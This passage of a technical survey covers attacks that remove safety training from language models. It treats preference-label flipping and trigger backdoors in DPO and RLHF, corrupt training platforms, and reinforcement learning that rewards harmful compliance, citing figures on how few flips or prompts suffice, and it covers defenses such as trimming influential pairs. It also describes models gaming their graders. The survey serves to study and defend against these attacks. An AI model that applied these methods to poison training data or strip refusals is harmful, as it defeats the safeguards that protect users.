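However, reusing existing text gives reversal no advantage over harmful supervised fine-tuning, because an attacker can also fine-tune directly on the harmful rejected answers and ignore the refusals. PATCHER uses answers from BeaverTails for both attacks. Reversal needs the same data as the supervised attack plus a refusal for each prompt, which a safety-trained model can easily generate.

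## When only some preference labels are reversed

Full reversal assumes that the attacker runs the training, whereas in partial reversal someone else runs it in good faith on data that the attacker has partly corrupted. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen through annotators. An attacker can sign up to label data, bribe existing annotators, or infect their devices with malware that submits false choices. Preferences have no correct answer to check against, so a false choice can pass for an unusual opinion. A company that supplies datasets could corrupt labels on a larger scale, and a training platform can alter the data after a customer uploads it.

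Most of these attackers control few labels and want to go unnoticed, so studies usually measure an attack by the share of preference pairs it has to change. Published figures vary from 0.3% to 25%, mainly because the studies differ in what the attacker wants and whether the attacker can also edit the prompts.

### Flipping labels and adding pairs

An attacker can flip the labels on existing pairs or add new pairs. An annotator who only chooses between two given answers can only flip labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) calls this label-only attack arguably the most realistic case. Somebody who contributes to a public dataset can also add pairs, and the new answers can teach the model things that the original data never contained.

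Flipping one label does more damage than adding one reversed pair, because it removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one. To cancel out 1,000 identical pairs, an attacker must flip 500 of them or add 1,000 reversed copies. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result that the number of added pairs an attacker needs grows in proportion to the dataset's size.

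### The flip share for identical pairs

Suppose a dataset consists of many copies of one safety pair, and the attacker flips a share $e$ of them (here $e$ is a fraction, not the constant 2.718). Identical pairs give the attacker nothing to choose between, so the flips have the same effect as random labeling errors at that rate. At a margin of $m$ in favor of the refusal, the slope of the average DPO loss is $\sigma(m)-(1-e)$, which is zero at the best margin:

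$$m^*=\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

With 5% of the copies flipped, the best margin is 2.94 in favor of the refusal. At 50% it is zero, and at 95% it is 2.94 in favor of the harmful answer.

By this formula, small attacks on identical pairs should fail. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a margin of 2.94 means that the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's has grown by a factor of 19<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 trillion, since training began. The attacker must flip more than half of the labels to reverse the direction of training, and even flipping 95% may not make the harmful answer more likely than the refusal. In the earlier worked example, the two answers became equally likely only at a margin of 4 in the harmful answer's favor, which would require flipping 98.2% of the copies.

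### Why chosen flips go further

A model can learn one preference for some prompts and the opposite preference for others, so the effect of flipping labels depends on the share flipped within a group of similar prompts. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pairs concern one topic and the attacker flips 190 of them. This is 1.9% of the dataset but 95% of the topic, so if the model treats the topic separately, its best margin there is 2.94 in the harmful direction. In practice, a network shares weights across topics, so clean pairs from other topics will partly counteract the flips.

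Wu and colleagues tested a method that flips the labels of the pairs most similar to the answers the attacker wants to promote. In a safety setting with LLaMA-7B, their best attacks flipped 0.3% of the labels and reached nearly 100% success, meaning that the corrupted reward model ranked the target answers above others. Changing this ranking is much easier than making a language model harmful in general, although they also report a significant effect on models trained with the corrupted rewards.

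An attacker can concentrate the flips by adding a fixed phrase, called a trigger, to some prompts and flipping the labels on only those pairs. Every pair with the trigger then has a flipped label and no other pair does, however small the attack is relative to the dataset. If the attack succeeds, it creates a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally until a user includes the trigger in a prompt.

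Some flips also have more influence than others. If a cleanly trained model already orders a pair correctly with a margin of 3, the pair's weight in the next update is 0.047$\beta$ with the correct label and 0.953$\beta$ with the label flipped, about 20 times as much. An attacker who can train a clean model first can look for such pairs.

### Flips in real language models

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of selection in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, the conference version of the study discussed earlier. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, after flipping either random pairs or the pairs that a cleanly trained model ordered most confidently. In the trigger version with Llama 2, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data,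 the average rating was 2.26 when a random 0.5% of the pairs were flipped and 3.42 when the most confidently ordered 0.5% were flipped. Random flips needed 4% of the data, about eight times as much, to reach a similar rating of 3.43.

The study's main figure of 0.5%, or about 212 pairs, depends on the trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that, without a trigger, flipping a chosen 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. By the flip-share formula, randomly flipping half of the labels leaves no information in them, so flipping the chosen quarter did about as much damage as erasing all the labels. The researchers call a 25% attack impractical. They conclude that people who collect preference data should check whether anyone has altered the prompts.

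Choosing the pairs also takes knowledge that an ordinary annotator lacks. The attacker needs the dataset and a cleanly trained copy of the victim's model, or something close to it. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, though Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%.

Filtering the data afterwards did not help much. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several methods from image classification that look for outliers in the loss, the gradients or the model's internal representations. Discarding the pairs with the highest loss missed most of the flips, while discarding those with the lowest loss removed about 60% of the flips chosen by confidence but far fewer of the others.

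Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied trigger attacks on Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They selected the pairs to flip at random and checked by hand whether the final model complied with harmful requests. For the smallest model, flipping 1.5% of the DPO pairs gave an attack success rate of 92.8% on prompts with the trigger, and flipping 2% gave 100%.

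They also tested an attack on two stages of training. Flipping 1% of the DPO pairs was enough for a 100% attack success rate if the attacker had first replaced 0.5% of the refusals in the supervised fine-tuning data (about 22 of 4,500) with harmful answers. When only the fine-tuning data was corrupted, DPO on clean data brought the success rate back to near zero. A developer who tested each stage separately would have underestimated the combined attack.

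Reinforcement learning with a reward model was harder to corrupt. When Sanderson and colleagues flipped 5% of the pairs used to train the reward model and then ran PPO, the attack success rate stayed near zero. The attack worked on the larger models only if they had first been trained on harmful demonstrations, and it failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model even after that training.

### Added pairs and a corrupt platform

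The harmful demonstrations may be necessary because reinforcement learning can only promote answers that the model sometimes writes. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, found evidence of such a limit in a different attack. They added pairs to public preference datasets to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, positively or negatively. The pairs made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another. They also put their invented answers into the supervised fine-tuning data.

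The researchers used Google's FLAN-T5 models, with 3 billion parameters for the reward model and 11 billion for the language model. Instead of PPO, they used best-of-N training, in which the language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on the chosen answers. They repeated this three times. They counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions became more common and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers by the end. By this standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attacks with a positive message, at least 95% of the top-ranked answers contained it.

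The attack always succeeded when more than 5.3% of the model's samples contained the desired mention before best-of-N training began. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that corrupting the reward model alone would probably work only for subjects that the language model already mentions often enough. A safety-trained model rarely gives harmful answers, which may be why flipping reward-model labels alone had so little effect in Sanderson and colleagues' work.

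The corrupted reward models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary comparisons, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. But a clean reward model chose few of the planted answers until they made up most of the samples. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest training the reward model and the language model on data from separate sources. Their results provide little evidence about refusals, since safety training does not discourage favorable remarks about a soft drink.

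A training platform faces fewer limits than a contributor, because it handles the whole dataset. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) describe a hypothetical platform that scans customers' data for a topic and flips only the relevant pairs. They took 6,192 of Anthropic's preference pairs, of which their classifier flagged 25% as containing hate speech, and flipped between a quarter and all of the flagged pairs, changing 6% to 25% of the dataset. Pathmanathan and colleagues considered changing 25% impractical, but a platform could do it without difficulty.

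Even flipping every flagged pair lowered the two reward models' accuracy only from 65.7% to 59.1% and from 66.7% to 63.4%. Entezami and Naseh then used PPO to train GPT-2 models of 117 to 762 million parameters. A clean reward model generally gave lower scores to models trained with corrupted rewards. This is weak evidence about current systems because the models were tiny, nobody checked the answers by hand, and the largest model's scores moved toward zero, which the researchers interpreted as lower-quality answers. The experiment is better evidence of how a platform could carry out the attack than of how harmful the result would be.

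### The smallest number of flips

Experiments can show that a certain number of flips is enough, but not that fewer would fail. For that, researchers turn to simplified models. Yang and colleagues assume log-linear DPO, where, as noted earlier, each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. The attacker picks a target model and calculates $g$, the gradient of the clean loss at that model's weights. Training will settle at the target if the chosen flips' vectors add up to $-g$. Each vector has a length of at most $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least

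$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. If the length of $g$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, that is 25. The formula seems to suggest that a small $\beta$ protects the model, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues found that real models became easier to corrupt as $\beta$ fell. The two findings need not conflict, because $g$ also depends on $\beta$.

The same reasoning yields robustness certificates, which are conditions under which no attack with $K$ flips can reach the target. Let $B$ be the length of the longest shift and $\mu$ the greatest similarity in direction between any two shifts, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. If the attacker needs to hit the target exactly, no set of $K$ flips can succeed when

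$$\lVert g\rVert^2>B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big)$$

With $B$ at 1, $K$ at 10 and $\mu$ at 0.2, the right side is 28, so ten flips can't reach any target for which $g$ is longer than $\sqrt{28}$, or about 5.3. If some shifts are parallel, the limit rises to 10, because ten parallel shifts could add up fully. Data with varied pairs is therefore harder to attack. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a dataset that fails it may still be safe.

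Finding the best set of flips is computationally hard in general, so Yang and colleagues developed two approximate methods. They planted successful attacks in small samples of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and checked whether the methods could find them. One sample had 7 planted flips among 50 pairs, and another had 10 among 401. Both methods found all 7 flips in the first sample. These tests confirm the theory in a log-linear model but do not show that seven flips could corrupt a chatbot.

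Kusaka and colleagues start from an attack that already works and ask how many of its flips are unnecessary. They assume a reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features, with learned weights. Let $\Phi$ be a matrix with one column for each pair of answers, giving the difference between their features, and let $z$ list the changes that an attack makes to the labels. Two attacks with the same value of $\Phi z$ produce the same reward model, so the attacker can look for the $z$ with that value that requires the fewest flips.

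If three pairs differ on a single feature by 1, 1 and 2, flipping the first two labels changes the sum of the differences by the same amount as flipping only the third. The attacker can therefore flip one label instead of two. Reducing the number of flips this way is possible when a dataset has many more pairs than the model has features. The exact result also assumes that the attacker can change labels by fractions, as if many annotators had voted on each pair.

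Kusaka and colleagues then tried the method on real language models: Phi-3.5-mini and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They began with an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make answers longer. Their method reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 pairs, and by 20% to 30% on one of 160,800 pairs. It made no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs because, with a fifth set aside for testing, there were fewer training pairs than model features. Some of these reductions also weakened the attack. For Phi-3.5-mini on the largest dataset, the attack used 30% fewer flips, but the increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%.

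The attacks differ too much in their aims for their percentages to form a ranking:

| Study | Model tested | Change to the data | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B reward model | 0.3% flipped | Target answers rank above others |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Language models of about 7 billion parameters | 0.5% flipped with a trigger, 25% without | More harmful answers |
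| Sanderson and colleagues | Language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | 2% flipped with a trigger | Compliance with harmful requests |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Language model of 11 billion parameters | 1% or 4.6% added | Mentions of a chosen subject |
| Entezami and Naseh | Language models under 1 billion parameters | 6% to 25% flipped | Lower scores from a clean reward model |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 2 | 3.5% to 4.6% flipped | Longer answers |
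| Yang and colleagues | Log-linear model | 7 of 50 pairs flipped | Closeness to a chosen target model |

### Trimming the most influential pairs

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues used their analysis of flips to design a defense. In a log-linear model, flipping a pair would cause a shift of the same size whether or not someone has already flipped it. A trainer can therefore calculate this size for every pair without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K Robust-DPO removes the $K$ pairs whose flips would cause the largest shifts and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K Robust-DPO keeps those pairs but gives them less weight, and the most influential pairs get the least.

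Trim-K comes with a guarantee against every attack of at most $K$ flips. Suppose there are $N$ pairs, and let $\delta$ be the largest possible shift among the pairs that remain. The gradient on the trimmed, corrupted data then differs from the gradient on the full, clean data by at most

$$b+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $b$ is the error caused by discarding good pairs. The second term limits the harm from flips that survive the trimming. With 1,000 pairs, $K$ at 50 and $\delta$ at 0.1, it is about 0.005. Yang and colleagues also prove that the weights of the defended model stay within a fixed distance of those that clean training would have produced, however long training lasts. That distance can be large if the loss is nearly flat. Soft-Trim-K has a similar guarantee.

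The proofs assume a log-linear model whose weights stay within a bounded region during training. They also require $K$, the trainer's guess at the number of flipped labels, to be at least the true number. If the guess is too high, the defense discards good data. The guarantee covers only flipped labels, not trigger attacks, which also change the prompts.

In the main experiment, the researchers flipped the labels on 30% of 160,000 training pairs, a level they describe as a severe stress test. They used KL divergence to measure how far each model's probabilities were from those of a cleanly trained model. When the most influential pairs were flipped, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K reduced it to 0.064. Trimming helped much less against flips chosen to reach a particular target, reducing the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118. In that test, both the defended and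 undefended models were trained with an extra penalty for moving away from the starting weights.

At smaller attack sizes, the error the defense introduced could outweigh the damage it prevented. This is a serious limitation, because the attacks that most concern developers involve a few percent of the data or less. The experiments were also limited to log-linear models, apart from preliminary tests on small nonlinear ones, so nobody yet knows how well trimming would protect a full language model.

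### Training without preference labels

Another response is to stop using outside preference labels. In June 2026, Sanderson and colleagues argued that GRPO is essentially robust to preference poisoning by design, because a fixed rule scores the model's answers instead of an annotator, leaving no preference labels for an attacker to flip. They did not test this claim, and they limited it to training on trusted, centrally controlled machines because other researchers have shown that attackers can poison GRPO when untrusted computers generate the answers.

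The argument is sound for tasks such as arithmetic, where a program can check the result. It is weaker for safety training, because no simple rule can determine whether an answer to a dangerous request is acceptable. Developers usually need a model to judge that, and if they train the judge on labeled preference pairs, an attacker can flip those labels, as Wu and colleagues did with their reward model. GRPO also starts from a model already trained in earlier stages, possibly on corrupted data.

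Even a grader that uses no preference data has to be trusted, because whoever controls it decides the score of every answer. Flipping some preference labels gives an attacker less control, since it changes only part of the evidence about which answers are better.

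## Rewarding harmful completions in reinforcement learning

In harmful reinforcement learning, the attacker controls the grader and gives harmful answers higher scores. The attacker does not need to change the training algorithm.

### The objective

Let $D_{\text{harm}}$ be a set of harmful requests and $r_{\text{harm}}(x,y)$ a score that rises with the harmfulness of answer $y$ to request $x$. In the version that Feng and colleagues give, the attacker maximizes

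$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{harm}},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\text{harm}}(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The attack's objective is the average harmfulness of the model's own answers, minus the KL penalty. It differs from the objective developers use only in what the score measures.

The penalty works against the attacker because it keeps the trained model close to a reference model that refuses. Its effect depends on $\beta$. As in the derivation of DPO, each answer's probability under the ideal trained model is its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose harmful answers score 1, everything else scores 0, and the starting model complies once in 1,000 tries. The ideal trained model then complies 13% of the time with $\beta$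 at 0.2 and 96% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1. These values of $\beta$ don't carry over directly to GRPO, which rescales the scores within each group.

Liu and colleagues therefore removed the penalty. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their attack success rate was 96.9% without the penalty, 94.1% with the penalty in the loss and 87.2% with the penalty subtracted from the reward. The penalty weakened the attack but did not stop it. Some attackers may want to keep it. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a small penalty so that the model would lose its refusals but keep its general abilities.

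### One round of training

In each round, the trainer picks a prompt, the model writes a group of rollouts, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm updates the model. The updated model writes the next rollouts, so the training text changes as the model does.

Suppose the model answers one harmful request four times, refusing three times and complying once, and the grader scores the answers 0, 0, 0 and 1. These scores match the earlier arithmetic example, and GRPO uses only the scores, so the advantages are again −0.58 for each refusal and +1.73 for the compliant answer. The update makes the refusals less likely and the compliant answer more likely. As before, a group with four equal scores provides no training signal.

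A developer doing safety training could score the same four answers the other way, giving each refusal 1 and the compliant answer 0. The mean rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and the standard deviation stays at 0.43, so each refusal gets an advantage of +0.58 and the compliant answer gets −1.73. These are the attack's advantages with their signs reversed. Replacing every score $r$ with $1-r$ has this effect on any set of scores. At the start of training, when the model still equals its reference and the KL penalty contributes no gradient, the gradients for safety training and the attack are exact opposites. The two runs then diverge because the models generate different rollouts.

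Researchers use reinforcement learning to make models safer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reward for harmful prompts that is higher when the final answer is safe and when the model identifies the harmful intent earlier in its reasoning. A different reward for harmless prompts discourages unnecessary refusals.

Liu and colleagues tested the reversal on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model without dedicated safety training. They kept the harmful prompts from their attack but reversed the scoring scale. The attack success rate fell from 29.1% to 0.4%. The model's average usefulness rating also fell, from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Usefulness may have fallen because they trained only on harmful prompts, so they never rewarded the model for answering harmless ones.

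### Finding the first harmful answer

Reinforcement learning can promote an answer only after the model has produced it. This is the exploration problem, and it makes a model that almost always refuses harder to attack. If each rollout complies with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one compliant rollout is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

With a pass/fail grader, a group teaches the model something only if it contains both compliant and noncompliant answers:

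| Chance that a rollout complies | Groups of eight with a compliant answer | Groups of eight with both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 57.0% |

The attack should therefore start slowly and then speed up. At a compliance rate of 1%, only about one group in 13 has any effect. Each success makes compliance slightly more likely, so more of the later groups have an effect. Progress slows again near the end, when almost every rollout complies.

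OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide warns customers about the same limit. It says that a model with a 0% success rate at a task "cannot bootstrap to higher performance levels" through this kind of training, and that a model already at the minimum or maximum score will not benefit. The guide is discussing ordinary tasks, but the limit applies equally to harmful ones.

However, a model that gives no harmful answers in a test of a few hundred requests may still give them occasionally, and an attacker could reward those answers. Before the attack by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave no fully harmful answers to the 520 requests in AdvBench, a common safety test, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The model also answered 5% of the requests in another test set harmfully before the attack. After the attack, it gave fully harmful answers to 97.3%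 of the AdvBench requests.

Drawing more rollouts per prompt should help an attacker when compliance is rare. Liu and colleagues used this method to raise the attack success rate from 84.0% to 94.1% on Qwen3-8B, which they describe as strongly aligned. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate hardly changed, from 96.9% to 97.0%. They conclude that stronger safety training takes more exploration to overcome. That is plausible, but they compared only two models, and Qwen3-8B also differs because it reasons before it answers.

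In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied how safety training affects exploration. They used GRPO to train 11 chat models of up to 14 billion parameters on simulated conversations. The reward was another language model's estimate of how satisfied the user would be. Half of the simulated users preferred short-sighted answers, such as answers that encouraged a harmful habit.

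When the chat models played a life coach, the larger ones ended up giving less harmful advice than the smaller ones. To separate the effect of size from that of safety training, the researchers also trained two pretrained models of about 7 billion parameters that had no safety training. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. The researchers conclude that safety training protected the larger chat models by making harmful advice so rare in their rollouts that there was little of it to reinforce.

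This protection was hard to predict. In two other settings, larger models became more harmful than smaller ones. The models' first answers also did not reliably predict how harmful they would become. Qwen chat models of 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all initially treated the vulnerable users no worse than the others, but the 4-billion-parameter model eventually became more harmful than smaller models in the same family.

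The protection would probably be weaker against a deliberate attack. A model in these experiments could also raise its score harmlessly, for example by asking the user questions. An attacker tries to design a reward that a model can raise only by behaving harmfully.

### Partial credit

The table is based on a grader that only passes or fails answers. OpenAI's *Graders* guide recommends a smooth score instead, because it shows the training algorithm which changes improve an answer. Researchers who study harmful reinforcement learning also use finer scores. Liu and colleagues used a judge that sorts answers into five levels, from refusal to full compliance, and Feng and colleagues used a model that gives continuous scores.

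With partial credit, more groups contain a completion that earns a reward. Suppose a model refuses 89% of the time, gives a vague partial answer 10% of the time and complies fully 1% of the time. If only full compliance earns a score, 7.7% of groups of eight contain a rewarded completion. If vague answers also earn a little credit, 61% do.

GRPO then magnifies the small differences. If four rollouts score 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, the mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the advantages are again −0.58 and +1.73. The vague answer is reinforced as strongly as the fully compliant answer was earlier. Once vague answers are common, a slightly more harmful one scores above the rest of its group, and training can move toward full compliance in stages.

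The magnification comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Feng and colleagues also tested RLOO (reinforce leave-one-out), which compares each score with the average of the other rollouts' scores but does not divide by the standard deviation. Under RLOO, the fully compliant answer in the first example gets an advantage of 1, while the vague answer in the second gets only 0.1.

GRPO magnifies errors in the scores too. If four refusals score 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, the last one gets an advantage of +1.73, even if the difference is random. Random errors tend to cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias does not. For example, if a grader slightly favors longer refusals, the model learns to write longer refusals.

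### What a harmfulness score measures

A harmfulness score can reflect whether the model complied, whether its answer is relevant and how much usable detail it contains. These qualities don't always occur together, since many jailbroken models comply but write nonsense.

The simplest approach is to reward compliance. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss model before releasing the weights. OpenAI added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. The model's refusal rate on such prompts fell to nearly 0%, while it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

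Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft had a judge separately rate how directly an answer addressed the request, how far it broke safety policy, and how specific and actionable it was. The combined score stays low if the answer is off topic, however harmful or detailed it is. Liu and colleagues gave their judge the request along with the answer, so it could also take relevance into account.

None of these scores directly measures whether the answer is correct. A judge can identify technical terms and detailed steps without determining whether the steps would work, so a model could get a high score by inventing convincing details.

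In its guide, OpenAI calls this kind of exploitation "grader hacking" and suggests comparing the grader's scores with ratings from human experts. A model that exploits the grader will get high scores from it despite poor ratings from the experts. An attacker without expert knowledge may not notice the difference and may end up with a model that only looks dangerous.

Gaming can also mislead researchers, especially when they use the same judge for training and testing. In its main experiments, *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to reward harmful answers and to measure how harmful the trained model was. The test prompts were new, but any weakness in the judge that the trained model had learned to exploit would also have raised its test scores.

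Liu and colleagues took more precautions. They used a different model as the judge for testing, and their attack success rate was still 93.7% when they replaced the judge used in training. The test judge's ratings matched human ratings exactly on 43 of 50 answers and were within one point on 48.

These checks make it unlikely that the quirks of one judge explain the result. However, the training judge, the test judge and the human raters all used the same descriptions of the five levels, which cover compliance with a harmful request but not the accuracy of the information. The high success rates are therefore good evidence that the models became willing to help, but weaker evidence that their help would work.

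### Whether the reward is "verifiable"

Liu and colleagues describe their attack as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which usually means training with an objective check on each answer, as in mathematics or programming. Their reward, however, is a language model's judgment of how far an answer violates a written policy.

There is a case for using the term because Liu and colleagues gave the judge an explicit policy and scale, and fixed its settings so that the same answer should always get the same score. This makes the scores more reproducible than the opinions of a changing group of human labelers.

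A reproducible score can still be consistently wrong. Unlike the correct answer to a sum, a harmfulness rating can depend on the choice of judge, as Wan and colleagues showed by comparing eight judges. "Model-judged" would more accurately describe a reward based on such ratings.

Huang and colleagues used both kinds of reward in the same training runs. A program scored harmless tasks, such as a number game, and a language model scored the answers to harmful requests.

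A program can check success at some dangerous skills. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. The model had internet access, so the researchers blocked websites that published solutions, and they saw no cheating. Training improved the model's performance only slightly. The original model had never refused these exercises, so the experiment tested its skill rather than its willingness to help.

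Willingness is harder to check objectively. A program can search an answer for refusal phrases, but rewarding every answer that lacks them would also reward nonsense.

### Judging answers instead of writing them

In harmful reinforcement learning, the attacker supplies a standard for judging answers instead of the written answers that harmful supervised fine-tuning needs. Tools for recognizing harmful answers already exist. Feng and colleagues, for example, used a reward model trained on safe and unsafe question-and-answer pairs. A developer could use the same kind of model to filter out harmful answers, because both uses need a score that rises with harmfulness.

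Liu and colleagues found that after supervised training on answers from an uncensored model, their models often added warnings to harmful answers. After reinforcement learning on a grader's scores, the models answered directly, without warnings. The grader's scale gives low ratings to cautious answers, so training probably discouraged the warnings.

They also tried supervised training on harmful answers followed by reinforcement learning. This raised the attack success rate faster at first, but reinforcement learning alone eventually reached a similar rate. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models they tested, the exploration problem seems to have delayed the attack rather than prevented it.

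## How much data each attack needs

HarmRLVR and GRP-Obliteration present harmful reinforcement learning as an attack that needs very little data. HarmRLVR uses 64 prompts, and GRP-Obliteration uses one. These figures include only the data the attacker supplies. The model writes the rest of the training text, which takes computing time to generate and score.

A method is more sample-efficient when it needs less of some resource to reach a stated result. A claim about sample efficiency means little unless it specifies both the resource and the result.

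### What to count

An attack's requirements can be measured in at least six units: prompts, written answers, preference pairs, rollouts, grader calls and computing time. A grader call is one scoring of one rollout. Computing time is usually given in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour).

Suppose three attackers start with the same 64 harmful prompts. The first uses supervised fine-tuning, the second uses reversed DPO, and the third uses GRPO with four rollouts per prompt. In one pass over the prompts, the GRPO run produces 64 × 4 = 256 rollouts, which the grader must all score.

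| Work in one pass over 64 prompts | Supervised fine-tuning | Reversed DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers prepared in advance | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Refusals prepared in advance | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Rollouts generated | 0 | 0 | 256 |
| Grader calls | 0 | 0 | 256 |
| Answers used in training | 64 | 128 | 256 |

On each pass, a supervised run reuses the same 64 answers, while a GRPO run generates 256 new ones. After 100 passes, the GRPO run has generated 25,600 answers from the same 64 prompts.

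How much a method saves depends on the unit of measurement. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) tests a way of choosing useful prompts for harmless reasoning tasks. Compared with choosing prompts uniformly at random, the method sped up training by a factor of 1.4 to 2.0, measured in steps. Compared with another selection method, it needed up to 69% fewer rollouts but saved 28% to 47% of the training time.

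The number of prompts is an especially poor measure of the work an attack takes. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), reinforcement learning on a single example can match training on thousands. The paper explains that the model already had the reasoning ability, and training only had to bring it out. The same explanation could apply to a safety-trained model that already knows how to answer harmful requests.

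### HarmRLVR's 64 prompts

In HarmRLVR, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Liu and colleagues chose 64 prompts from a public safety benchmark to cover 16 categories of harm. They used these prompts to attack five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with GRPO. For comparison, they also ran supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts, with harmful answers written by an uncensored 27-billion-parameter model.

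The test used 820 other harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. An answer counted as a success only if the judge gave it 5 out of 5 for harmfulness. Each attack success rate in the table below is the average of the two benchmarks' rates. The last two columns give the number of answers per pass times the number of passes.

| Model | Before the attack | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Supervised answers processed | Rollouts generated |
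|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.8% | 84.3% | 96.9% | 1,600 | 25,600 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6% | 87.2% | 97.8% | 2,240 | 25,600 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5% | 79.6% | 94.8% | 2,560 | 51,200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0% | 84.5% | 96.5% | 2,560 | 51,200 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 89.7% | 94.1% | 2,880 | 204,800 |

The attack success rate averaged 96.01% across the five models after reinforcement learning and 85.05% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning did better on every model, but it also used 11 to 71 times as many answers. Its advantage was smallest on Qwen3-8B, even though it took the most extra work there. For that model, Liu and colleagues drew 16 rollouts per prompt instead of four and had the grader score the reasoning and the final answer separately, which doubles the number of scores.

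Attack success fell slowly as Liu and colleagues reduced the number of prompts. On Llama-3-8B, they measured 98.15% with 314 prompts, 96.86% with 64, 93.87% with 43, 91.40% with 20 and 89.10% with 10. Even 10 prompts without answers did better than 64 prompts with written answers, which gave 84.28%. This comparison is the paper's strongest evidence that the attack without answers is more efficient per prompt, because the model, test requests and judge were the same.

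The result also held on two other benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Reinforcement learning reached 97.0% on both, while supervised fine-tuning reached 81.5% and 77.0% respectively.

However, the measure of success favors reinforcement learning. On Llama-3-8B, the average harmfulness rating was 4.96 out of 5 after reinforcement learning and 4.81 after supervised fine-tuning, a much smaller difference than the 12.6-point gap in attack success. Most of the supervised model's failures must therefore have fallen just short of the top rating. Supervised models often added warnings to their answers. The grader used in reinforcement learning also had the same five-level scale as the judge used in testing, so the model was trained directly toward the top rating. Supervised fine-tuning instead trained the model to imitate another model's answers, whatever their rating.

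The saving in written answers may also be worth less than it seems, because an uncensored model produced the 64 answers in this experiment and the attacker did not have to write them by hand. Reinforcement learning replaced that model with one that judged answers. The saving could matter more for specialist topics, if the attacker can find a model that recognizes a good answer but none that can write one. Liu and colleagues did not test that case.

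### The weak DPO result

Liu and colleagues also tried DPO on Llama-3-8B. They paired each of the 64 harmful answers from the supervised baseline with a refusal and marked the harmful answer as preferred. The attack success rate was 42.41%, about half the supervised rate. Two attacks that only disguise the request, without any training, had higher success rates of 46.0% and 70.0%.

They attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers being too different. A detailed harmful answer by one model and a refusal differ in length, style and content. The model being trained can then learn to tell the two apart without learning to write the harmful one, which would explain the repeated requests described earlier.

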